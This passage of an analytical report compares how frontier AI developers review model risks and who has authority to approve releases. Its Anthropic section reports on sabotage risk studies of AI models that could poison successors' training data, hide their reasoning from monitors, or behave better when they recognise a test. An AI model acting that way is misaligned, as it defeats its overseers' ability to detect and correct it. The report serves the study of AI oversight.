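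eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) also reported the planned rewrite, but no new version appears to have come out by mid-November. The latest entries on OpenAI's *Safety* news page on 9 November were about other subjects. OpenAI did revise its Model Spec on 29 October, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported, but that document describes how models should behave and not who approves them. The April 2025 rules on who decides therefore seem to remain in force, alongside newer practices that OpenAI has described only in separate posts.

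### OpenAI against the seven checks

| Check | What OpenAI has published | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | The SAG advises the chief executive or his designee. Executives brief the board's committee, which also has contact with safety staff | Whether the SAG's chair can meet the committee without executives present |
| Appointment and removal | Leadership appoints the chair and members. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew | The full current membership, and whether leadership can remove someone during a term |
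| Pay and equity | Neither framework covers reviewers' pay | Whether bonuses depend on launches, and how many shares reviewers hold |
| Access to evidence | The SAG receives the two reports and other relevant material, and can request deeper tests | Whether members see the raw results or use the model themselves |
| Authorship of the tests | OpenAI staff develop or choose the tests, and the SAG approves the threat models | Who writes each report, and whether SAG members review work from their own teams |
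| Power after an objection | The SAG can only advise. Leadership can reject its advice or decide without it, and the board can delay or reverse a release | How often leadership has rejected a recommendation |
| Disclosure of dissent | OpenAI records the SAG's reasoning, and employees can request a summary | Whether any model went out against the SAG's advice |

OpenAI's review process is strongest on access to evidence. The SAG receives a structured account of both capabilities and safeguards, and it can ask for more when that account is insufficient. The process is weaker on how reviewers are appointed and what power they have after they object. Each weakness makes the other worse, because the executive who can reject the group's advice also chooses its members. Nothing published shows that Altman has used this power to install compliant reviewers, but the rules would not prevent it, and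 outsiders would find it hard to detect while the membership is not public.

The largest gap in OpenAI's disclosures is how it pays its reviewers. The Next Web reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes it more important to know how much stock its reviewers hold. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as alleging an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Information about reviewers' pay would help test that allegation. Some evidence may also come from the outside evaluators described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, who work inside the company.

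The SAG's advice may still carry weight when an executive overrides it, because the group's written reasoning remains on record. The board's committee can demand that document, and employees can ask to see a summary. If the group warned against launching Heron, Altman would have to consider how the document would look after an accident. But the committee would need to know about the warning to ask for the document. Unless safety staff or another employee told the committee, it might hear of the disagreement only from the executive who had overruled the group, and perhaps only after the launch.

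## Who reviews and who decides at Anthropic?

At Anthropic, two people share a decision that one person makes at OpenAI. Under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy as a result. The board usually learns of the decision afterwards. Anthropic has published some of its reviewers' criticism, so readers can compare the rules with what happened.

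### The officer, the board and the trust

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic expects the officer to approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, check major contracts against the policy, make sure the work has enough resources and interpret the policy in unclear cases. The officer also receives reports from staff who think the company has broken the policy. One person therefore runs the system and judges much of its performance, which the IIA's rules would not allow an internal auditor to do.

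Specialists assess the risks and draft a risk report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and gaps in the evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the officer then review the draft and the internal comments and decide whether to approve the report. After approving it, they must promptly send the report, their decisions and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from management that can elect some of Anthropic's directors.

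A critic at Anthropic can therefore expect her comments to reach the directors without anyone asking for them, which OpenAI's framework does not promise, but they arrive after the decision. The exception concerns marginal risk, the danger that Anthropic's models add to what other companies' models already pose. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This extra approval is sensible because a company in a race will be tempted by that argument. However, the two executives approve the report's reasoning, so they have a good deal of control over whether the exception applies.

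Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, not with each new model. If it starts using a model internally between reports, the next report must discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For an internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish one after recognising this. Each decision therefore depends on the officer's approval rather than on a published report, and outsiders learn much less about that approval than about the report.

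Staff who object have some protection. They can report a suspected breach anonymously, and at least one executive who receives such reports does not answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must also receive it. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports. Anthropic also promises not to retaliate, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees raising safety concerns in public. Unlike OpenAI's leadership, the executives cannot rewrite the policy alone, because the board must approve changes after consulting the trust.

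### What version 3 changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic was publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains that general commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

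The company's reason for dropping the required pause is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument against a long pause by a single company, but a less convincing reason to drop the rule for a particular release, where a pause may last a few weeks. Under version 3, a reviewer who found Heron's safeguards inadequate would usually have to persuade two executives that a pause was justified, whereas before she could have pointed to a commitment that required one.

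One firm commitment to delay remains. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic itself judges whether those conditions hold. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified in its log of policy changes that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, which leaves the decision to its executives' discretion.

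Critics have treated the change as a retreat. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin listed it among reasons to question what kind of company Anthropic is. Amodei answered with a list of choices that had disadvantaged the company, including strictly filtering biology requests and delaying Mythos. Those choices are evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes accept a disadvantage for the sake of safety, but outsiders have no promise that they will do so again.

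Version 3 replaced the old commitment with the risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals on which Anthropic grades its own progress. Anthropic describes these goals as ambitious but not hard commitments. The policy now depends more on how well the company explains its decisions, so who checks those explanations matters more.

Anthropic has also changed some of its thresholds. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups. Since May it has covered models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that Anthropic reported in August that its models may give such groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said it made the change to track the danger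 better. That may be true, but a company that changes a threshold when its models are close to it needs someone else to confirm that the new one is better and not just easier to stay under.

### When outsiders must review a report

The policy requires an outside review only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if automating AI research has plausibly helped double the pace of progress. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can make that finding. A heavily redacted report on a model just below the capability threshold would not need an outside review.

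The trust can also request a review. It gained this power in version 3.2, on 29 April 2026, along with the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Reviewing organisations, the individuals who do the work and their managers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. By mid-August the trust had not requested a review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi wrote that in the trust's place he would at minimum request one next time.

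Outside reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then the two executives have already approved the report. The reviewers can embarrass the company or improve the next report, but on this timetable they cannot inform the decision they are reviewing. Anthropic hopes to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this. About once a year, it also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its conclusions were right.

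Anthropic judges that the capability threshold has not been crossed, so the reviews METR published between October 2025 and May 2026 were voluntary. They are the best evidence of how Anthropic handles criticism.

### The pilot report of 2025

In October 2025, Anthropic published a trial version of the kind of report it expected to need for more dangerous models. Samuel Bowman, Misha Wagner, Fabien Roger and Holden Karnofsky wrote it. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed it for the Alignment Stress-Testing team, an internal group that tests the company's arguments for safety. METR wrote a separate review.

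In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not completely negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The team claimed that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next. They then examined nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors.

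No decision depended on the pilot's result, because Anthropic (2025) had determined that Opus 4 did not cross the threshold that would require such a report, and the model was already in use. The pilot therefore tested whether reviewers would be candid, but not whether they would persist in opposing a launch.

Both sets of reviewers could read the passages Anthropic redacted from the public version and saw evidence that was not in the report. The Stress-Testing team had already written an assessment of the evidence that Opus 4 fell below the threshold. METR received the draft of the team's review, samples of data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the internal evidence on the threshold.

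METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one, a volunteer, by the time it published. The *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a weak check on a whole company's answers. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown.

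One of METR's questions led to a correction. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic's monitoring relies partly on reading that text. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first told METR that the amount of such pressure in training was negligible. METR could not block anything, but when it asked for details, the company investigated and found that the amount might not have been negligible. The report team revised parts of the report, and Anthropic moved away from this kind of pressure in newer models.

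Both reviews endorsed the overall risk assessment but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After revisions on both sides, three significant and nine minor issues remained.

Two of the significant issues concerned concealment. METR thought Opus 4 might be able to pursue a bad goal without writing anything about it, because simple reasoning of that kind may not need many steps. It also thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and behaves better than it otherwise would. The remaining issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it estimated the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage. If poisoning training data is easier than Anthropic assumed, the model's unreliability at complex tasks is less reassuring. METR still agreed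 the risk was low, mostly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

The report team did not accept every criticism. Bowman and colleagues thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but they chose to publish without waiting for consensus. This is better for readers than an agreed text with the objections removed. It also means that publication never required the reviewers' agreement, just as release does not require it under the present policy.

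### Opus 4.6 and the weeks after launch

By early 2026 Anthropic was finding it harder to show that its models were below the threshold for automated AI research. To avoid relying only on subjective judgements about the threshold, it had promised to write a sabotage report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, shortly after the model's launch.

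METR reports in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that it read the five passages redacted from the public version of Anthropic's report, and that it received a draft of the internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low but not negligible.

METR (2026) was less confident in the details. It found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments, and again worried that the model might behave differently when it recognised a test. It also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, which suggested there could be more. METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

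Weeks of uneventful public use are good evidence about a model, but a review meant to guide a release has to be done before that evidence exists. METR's agreement in March therefore does not show that Anthropic had an equally strong case in February.

### The staff survey

The same problem was more serious in METR's next review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first full report under version 3, covered sabotage, automated research and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons risk. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, and the other three risks as either very low or very low but not negligible. Anthropic concluded that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test", partly because continuing kept the company in a position to do beneficial things. Because Anthropic counted its own competitive position as a benefit, it had an obvious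 interest in the result, which makes independent checks on its risk estimates more important.

METR reviewed only the section on automated research. The danger is that AI might automate so much research that progress speeds up abruptly, which could upset the balance of power between countries or give a misaligned model more opportunities to do harm. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating the work of the company's researchers. Because the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

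The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the chance was very low.

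At first, five of the 16 participants chose a different answer from the rest. Anthropic contacted those five and said in the model's system card that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote in its Risk Report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) found that Anthropic had miscounted this missing answer as a no.

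Following up on only one kind of answer is a problem because nobody would have found out if some of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that employees may have felt more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

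The survey's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. Its title referred to the capability threshold, and its opening described their answers as a main input to deciding whether the model had crossed it. The key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR doubted that employees could judge the matter well regardless of the wording, because its own trials with software developers had made it sceptical of people's estimates of AI's effect on their work. It recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an option for a chance below 1%.

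METR also objected to the wider argument, saying that ruling out full automation is not enough because AI that ran all the experiments while people chose the research direction could still speed up progress enormously. A better-run survey would not have answered this objection, because Anthropic had asked its staff about the wrong level of automation.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied substantially on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any important field of research. Anthropic's private evidence helped but was not enough. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

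An internal review can thus reach the right answer with poor evidence. This matters because models keep improving, and the same survey might have been just as reassuring about a model much closer to the threshold. METR's criticism did have some effect, since METR expected Anthropic to correct the description of the missing answer. METR published two reviews, one of the original text and one that allowed for the change, and recommended that readers use the review of the original.

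Anthropic's agreement with METR let the company redact sensitive information and, during the pilot, veto publication of the whole review. It did neither. METR could say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that under a later arrangement Anthropic cannot forbid publication, and METR staff have access similar to that of the company's own risk team.

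### Lapses disclosed in August 2026

Anthropic began reporting its own failures before the risk reports existed. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

Anthropic's second risk report, the August *Risk Report* (2026), disclosed more serious lapses. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had run 133 million chats with contractors while its filters against bioweapon requests were off. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, appears to describe the same lapse, calling it an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier. After disclosing the lapse, Anthropic retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons,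 though not above "low".

Real-time filters were among the main protections that Anthropic had cited for that risk in February. METR did not review the February sections on weapons, so no independent published review covered the part of the report where the problem lay. METR might not have found the problem anyway, because a reviewer who reads documents and asks questions learns what the company believes about its filters, and the company did not know about the gap. Someone would have had to check the logs to find it, which is closer to the work of the internal auditors that Schuett and Gomez and colleagues describe.

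Anthropic also disclosed an error in the training data for its Mythos 5 model. According to Webull, the model learned some undesirable behaviour that it was only supposed to learn to flag. Anthropic said it caught and fixed the problem during training. The company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", a change Axios linked to recent cybersecurity incidents. It was also less confident than before about automated research, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models.

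The August report deserves credit for its disclosures, which made Anthropic look worse and which few outsiders could have made. Its conclusions are harder to assess. Thezvi complained that Anthropic several times conceded versions of his objections without changing its conclusions, and he found it odd that cyberattacks were not one of the main categories of risk. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the misalignment assessment. The Next Web notes that Claude read about an incident that Anthropic redacted from the public version. Claude may spot errors that people miss, but its review of a safety case for Claude models is not independent.

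### Anthropic against the seven checks

| Check | What Anthropic has published | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | The board and the trust receive internal comments on each risk report after the executives approve it | To whom the Stress-Testing team reports, and whether it can meet directors without executives present |
| Appointment and removal | The policy requires a Responsible Scaling Officer but sets no rule for appointing or dismissing one | Who can reassign the officer or a member of the Stress-Testing team |
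| Pay and equity | Outside reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The policy has no such rule for staff | How many shares internal reviewers hold, and whether their bonuses depend on releases |
| Access to evidence | The Stress-Testing team saw the redacted text in 2025 and 2026. At least 200 employees receive each full risk report | Whether reviewers can inspect logs and safeguards for themselves |
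| Authorship of the tests | In the pilot, different people wrote the report and the internal review | How much of the evidence came from tests that the reviewers had designed or run |
| Power after an objection | The chief executive and the officer decide. The board and the trust must approve only if marginal risk plays a major role | Whether the officer can block a release that the chief executive wants |
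| Disclosure of dissent | Anthropic published both pilot reviews. The policy sends internal comments to the board and the trust but does not require publication | Whether anyone has objected to a release and lost |

Anthropic does best on disclosure. Its directors receive criticism automatically, and the public has been able to read detailed objections to its assessments. Its pay and equity are as opaque as OpenAI's, and it is also preparing to sell shares to the public. It began presenting the offering to investors on 10 November 2026, according to its *Announcements* page.

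The officer's power is the hardest to judge. The policy gives the final decision to the chief executive and the officer together, and lists approving deployment decisions among the officer's duties. On a strict reading, this lets the officer refuse. But the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two, and no rule protecting the officer's job afterwards. The chief executive might be able to replace an officer who refuses, which makes the veto much weaker than it appears on paper.

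### Free to criticise, unable to block

The Alignment Stress-Testing team has no such power, even formally. The policy's procedures require internal comments on a risk report but do not mention the team, so its role is a matter of practice. The team used that role well in the pilot. Ziegler and Hubinger read the full evidence and signed a review that questioned parts of their colleagues' argument, and Anthropic published it, though few companies let employees question their colleagues' work publicly like this.

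Suppose the team concluded, two days before Heron's launch, that the evidence for the model's safety was inadequate. It could put its objection in writing, and the board and the trust would eventually see it if it was part of the comments on a risk report. If Heron were launching between reports, the policy would guarantee this only if someone also reported a breach of the rules. The chief executive and the officer could read the objection, disagree and release the model the same day.

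There is no public example of the Stress-Testing team telling Anthropic not to launch a model, though Anthropic's willingness to publish criticism is well established. The pilot concerned a model already in use, and METR's later reviews appeared after Opus 4.6 had launched. In each case the reviewers accepted the conclusion but disputed the reasons for it, so Anthropic never had to choose between its reviewers' advice and a release.

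## How do Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI arrange review?

OpenAI and Anthropic both name the executives who decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI also have safety frameworks, which are no longer unusual. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with one. But a framework may describe a company's tests in detail without making clear who reviews the results and who can stop a release.

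### Tests the developers cannot see

Google DeepMind separates the tests used to improve a Gemini model from those that inform its release. The model team runs the first kind, called development evaluations, throughout training, using public benchmarks or internal tests. If Heron were a Gemini model and gave too many dangerous answers in March, its engineers could see which prompts produced them, adjust the training and try the same prompts again in April.

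This helps engineers fix Heron but is a poor way to judge it, because repeatedly working with the same prompts may produce a model that handles those prompts well and similar ones badly. Google DeepMind therefore also uses assurance evaluations, which a group outside the model team runs to inform release decisions. The group withholds its prompts from the developers and gives them only general findings. For example, Heron's engineers might learn that the model was weak on questions about explosives, but they could not train it on the exact questions it would face next time.

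Of the six companies, Google DeepMind is the clearest about who writes the tests. Its arrangement is close to the separate testing that Schuett describes, but it does less to inform outsiders. In April 2025, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had completed both kinds of evaluation before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. A week after first saying this, the company had still not published a model card, so the public had to trust that the evaluations had been done.

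The group that runs assurance evaluations is independent of the model team but not of Google. It is unclear how much of Google's current testing works this way. In its summary of the model card for Google's newest frontier model, thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* lists training and deployment evaluations, red-teaming, and ethics and safety reviews. That list doesn't show whether evaluators outside the model team still keep their prompts from it.

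### Who accepts the risk at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) covers the most severe risks. It sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. This version adds Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that may appear earlier.

Before Heron's first public release, Google DeepMind would test how close the model was to each critical level. It would also set an alert threshold to catch a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If Heron reached the critical level for cyberattack, staff would develop safeguards, assess the residual risk and write a safety case. The company could release Heron to customers only after "the appropriate governance function" had found the residual risk acceptable.

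That is an approval gate, but the framework does not identify who operates it. Its governance section is a single paragraph, which states that the company has clearly defined everyone's responsibilities but does not list them. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new capability levels but calls the governance section "thin".

An earlier version of the framework, version 2.0, was more specific. According to a late 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, it gave examples of the bodies that would approve the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) The AGI Safety Council would also periodically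 review how the company was carrying out the framework.

According to Google DeepMind (2025), the Responsibility and Safety Council reviews ethics and safety assessments, monitors emerging risks and puts safeguards in place. Under the Three Lines Model, this mixes first-line and second-line roles, because the council may review measures it helped to introduce.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) states that another body, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, reviews model launches and approves releases. A separate AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board, makes recommendations on long-term risks and opportunities. Google does not describe the council as having a say over particular launches.

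Heron therefore probably goes from the testers to the Responsibility and Safety Council, and then to the Launch Review forum. Google has not confirmed that the forum is the "governance function" in the framework. It also has not explained whether the council could stop the forum from approving a model, or whether a senior executive could overrule both. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also found it unclear which body could halt a deployment independently of executives.

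The framework also leaves some uses of a model outside this gate. For misuse, such as help with a cyberattack, the residual risk must be acceptable only for external deployment, because Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions enough to manage the risk from its own staff. For misalignment and automated AI research, the requirement also covers "high-risk" internal deployment, so whoever classifies an internal use determines whether the requirement applies to it. Further development requires adequate security but no finding that the deployment safeguards are adequate. The company can also skip the full capability assessment for a small release to trusted testers if the governance function accepts the risk.

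Google DeepMind may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other companies' models when it judges misuse risk. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker protections, Google DeepMind can conclude that releasing Heron would add little danger. If OpenAI lowered its requirements for such a reason, it would have to say so publicly. Anthropic would need approval from its board and its trust if the argument played a major role. Google DeepMind's rules for accepting risk contain neither condition.

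Google DeepMind fully assesses later versions of a model only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the case for accepting the risk. A full assessment by a senior body each time would hardly be practical, as the company's *Model cards* page lists eight Gemini cards published or updated between 13 August and 5 November 2026. To guard against small improvements adding up to a dangerous one, the company compares a new version with the last one that had a full assessment, which may not be its immediate predecessor.

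Gemini 4 Argon was a test of these rules. thezvi quotes Google DeepMind's finding that, without safeguards, the model might be approaching critical levels for cyberattack and biological weapons, and a tracked level for evading human oversight. Google DeepMind added safeguards and released the model. The model card reported that red-teaming results had "satisfied required launch thresholds", a phrase that gives little indication of how demanding the thresholds were.

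Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is 217 pages long and has sections on independent outside testing. It also contains broad assessments of risks that no single test can settle, including one that found AI had not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end. Thezvi thinks such holistic judgements work in a company with a strong safety culture and fail completely in one that only wants to look safe. Who makes these judgements matters more as the tests become less conclusive, and Google DeepMind describes that part least.

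Outsiders can examine Google DeepMind's published reasoning. *Lessons from External Review of a Frontier AI Safety Case* (2026) checked the logic of one of the company's published safety cases and worked through four ways harm could occur. The company clarified what its main claim meant and had a chance to comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved. This kind of review can reveal flaws in an argument, but it cannot show who inside Google had read the argument or whether anyone there had objected to it.

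### Microsoft and the Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models and trains its own, so it has needed two kinds of review. Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most capable models. The board's procedures date from 2021, and Microsoft described the board in the safety policies it published for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023.

The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, either before a model's first release or before one of them used it in a product. Staff then prepared documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks. These could include results from adversarial testing and third-party evaluations. By the time of the summit, the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. OpenAI described the board's role as approving decisions by either company to deploy such models,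 which on paper gives the board a veto.

A board drawn from Microsoft and OpenAI had an advantage over a purely internal committee, because a member who objected to the other company's launch would not depend on that company's chief executive for her job. Her own company would still make money from the launch, however, so the board was less independent than a regulator or an auditor with no stake in the product. It also relied on both companies to submit their launches for approval, which they did not always do.

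Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025 for models it develops itself. The process begins with a quick screening of a model's general abilities. A model that does well enough is then tested more deeply for its ability to help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and operate with advanced autonomy. Microsoft rates each risk from low to critical, and a model rated high or critical needs safeguards that reduce the risk to medium or below.

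Staff send their assessments from before and after safeguards were applied to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or to their delegates. They attach a recommendation in which they argue that the safeguards are adequate and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executives make the final decision and must also judge whether staff tried in good faith to discover everything the model can do. That duty is valuable because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, but an executive who wants to launch has little reason to question the testing.

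At Microsoft, as at OpenAI, executives decide after specialists make recommendations. Microsoft says its framework is subject to independent internal audit and board oversight, which is close to what Schuett wanted frontier developers to adopt. An auditor could check whether the executives had received an honest account of Heron's abilities, though the framework does not commit Microsoft to publishing the findings.

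### Meta's leadership team and its questionnaires

The Future of Life Institute reports that under version 1.1 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, dated July 2025, a team assesses the residual risk after testing and safeguards. Research and product teams review the result, joined "as needed" by a group from several disciplines. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more testing or halts it.

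Under that path, people who want to release Heron could be among its reviewers, and the broader group might never see it. The institute could not tell who was on the leadership team. It also found that the framework did not mention internal or external audits, or a way for staff to report concerns without retaliation.

Meta has since produced an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, so the 2025 rules may no longer apply in full. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* places the documents for Meta's Muse Spark model in a newer generation of safety reporting, which sets out thresholds, outside evaluations and the route to release more explicitly. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute credited Meta with explaining in more detail how it identifies risks, but asked it to establish a way to audit the framework.

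Meta reviews new features on Instagram, WhatsApp and its other products through a different process. In May 2025, the American broadcaster NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its plans and usually get an immediate decision, with a list of risks and the conditions it had to meet. The team itself would then confirm that it had met them. Previously, human reviewers had to approve a change before it could reach users. NPR reported that Meta was considering automated review even for sensitive subjects, including AI safety and risks to young people.

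Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex problems. It also said it audited the automated system's decisions. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at the company, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not primarily judge them on privacy. In his experience, self-assessment could turn into a box-ticking exercise.

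Automating routine reviews is reasonable if it leaves experts more time for difficult ones, but a risky change may be misclassified as routine. If a team fails to realise that a feature will expose teenagers to strangers, its questionnaire answers may lead to the feature being treated as low-risk, and nobody with different knowledge will have looked at it. Meta's audits would catch this only if the auditors examined the feature itself as well as the questionnaire. A company can therefore keep a mandatory review while leaving most of the reviewer's work to the people under review. NPR's report concerned product reviews, so it does not show that Meta approves frontier models by questionnaire.

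### What xAI names and what is missing

xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 is more specific about what the company measures than about who acts on the results. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company linked deployment to thresholds on benchmarks and planned to give some users access to functions it withheld from others. It would assign each risk an owner, who was also responsible for reducing it. In an emergency it might close accounts, shut systems down temporarily or notify the authorities. Employees could also report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies.

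The framework did not explain how xAI would decide whether to release a model, and it named no body to oversee the risk owners. It allowed that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified. Other companies also weigh benefits against risks, but xAI did not specify who would do so. If Heron failed a test and its risk owner recommended a delay, no published rule would determine who had to heed the recommendation.

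xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) refers to a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework instead, so the company's rules may have changed. The card describes tests for malicious use and loss of control, along with assessments of cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is therefore wrong to suppose that xAI publishes no safety testing. But in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment, and concluded that this made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". It also found no tests of whether xAI's models could automate AI research, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

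### How far the grades can be trusted

The institute's index grades most of these companies, but not Microsoft. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts in AI and its governance assessed nine companies on 37 indicators. For governance and accountability, they gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

These governance grades rest on four indicators. Three concern whistleblowing: whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and whether employees can use it safely in practice. The fourth concerns the company's legal structure. A company could therefore earn a respectable grade even if its chief executive were free to ignore its reviewers.

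The index's grade for safety frameworks covers who owns a risk and who independently oversees it, as well as how companies identify, measure and reduce risks. Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The experts could weight the parts of the grade as they chose, so the written recommendations are more useful on independence. The institute recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and that Google DeepMind establish clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit.

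The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relied mainly on public documents, supplemented by a survey, and had to assume that official reports were truthful. Companies control what they disclose, so it is hard to tell a company with poor safeguards from one that says little about them. Five of the nine companies answered the survey. xAI did not, for the first time since the index began, so its F may partly reflect a lack of information. This makes the grade less certain, but it is no reason to assume that xAI has better arrangements.

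Documents can also make a company's practices look better than they are. The institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

The experts' grades are based on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, so they do not reflect OpenAI's July reorganisation of its safety staff, Anthropic's current policy or the release of Gemini 4 Argon.

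### Six companies against the seven checks

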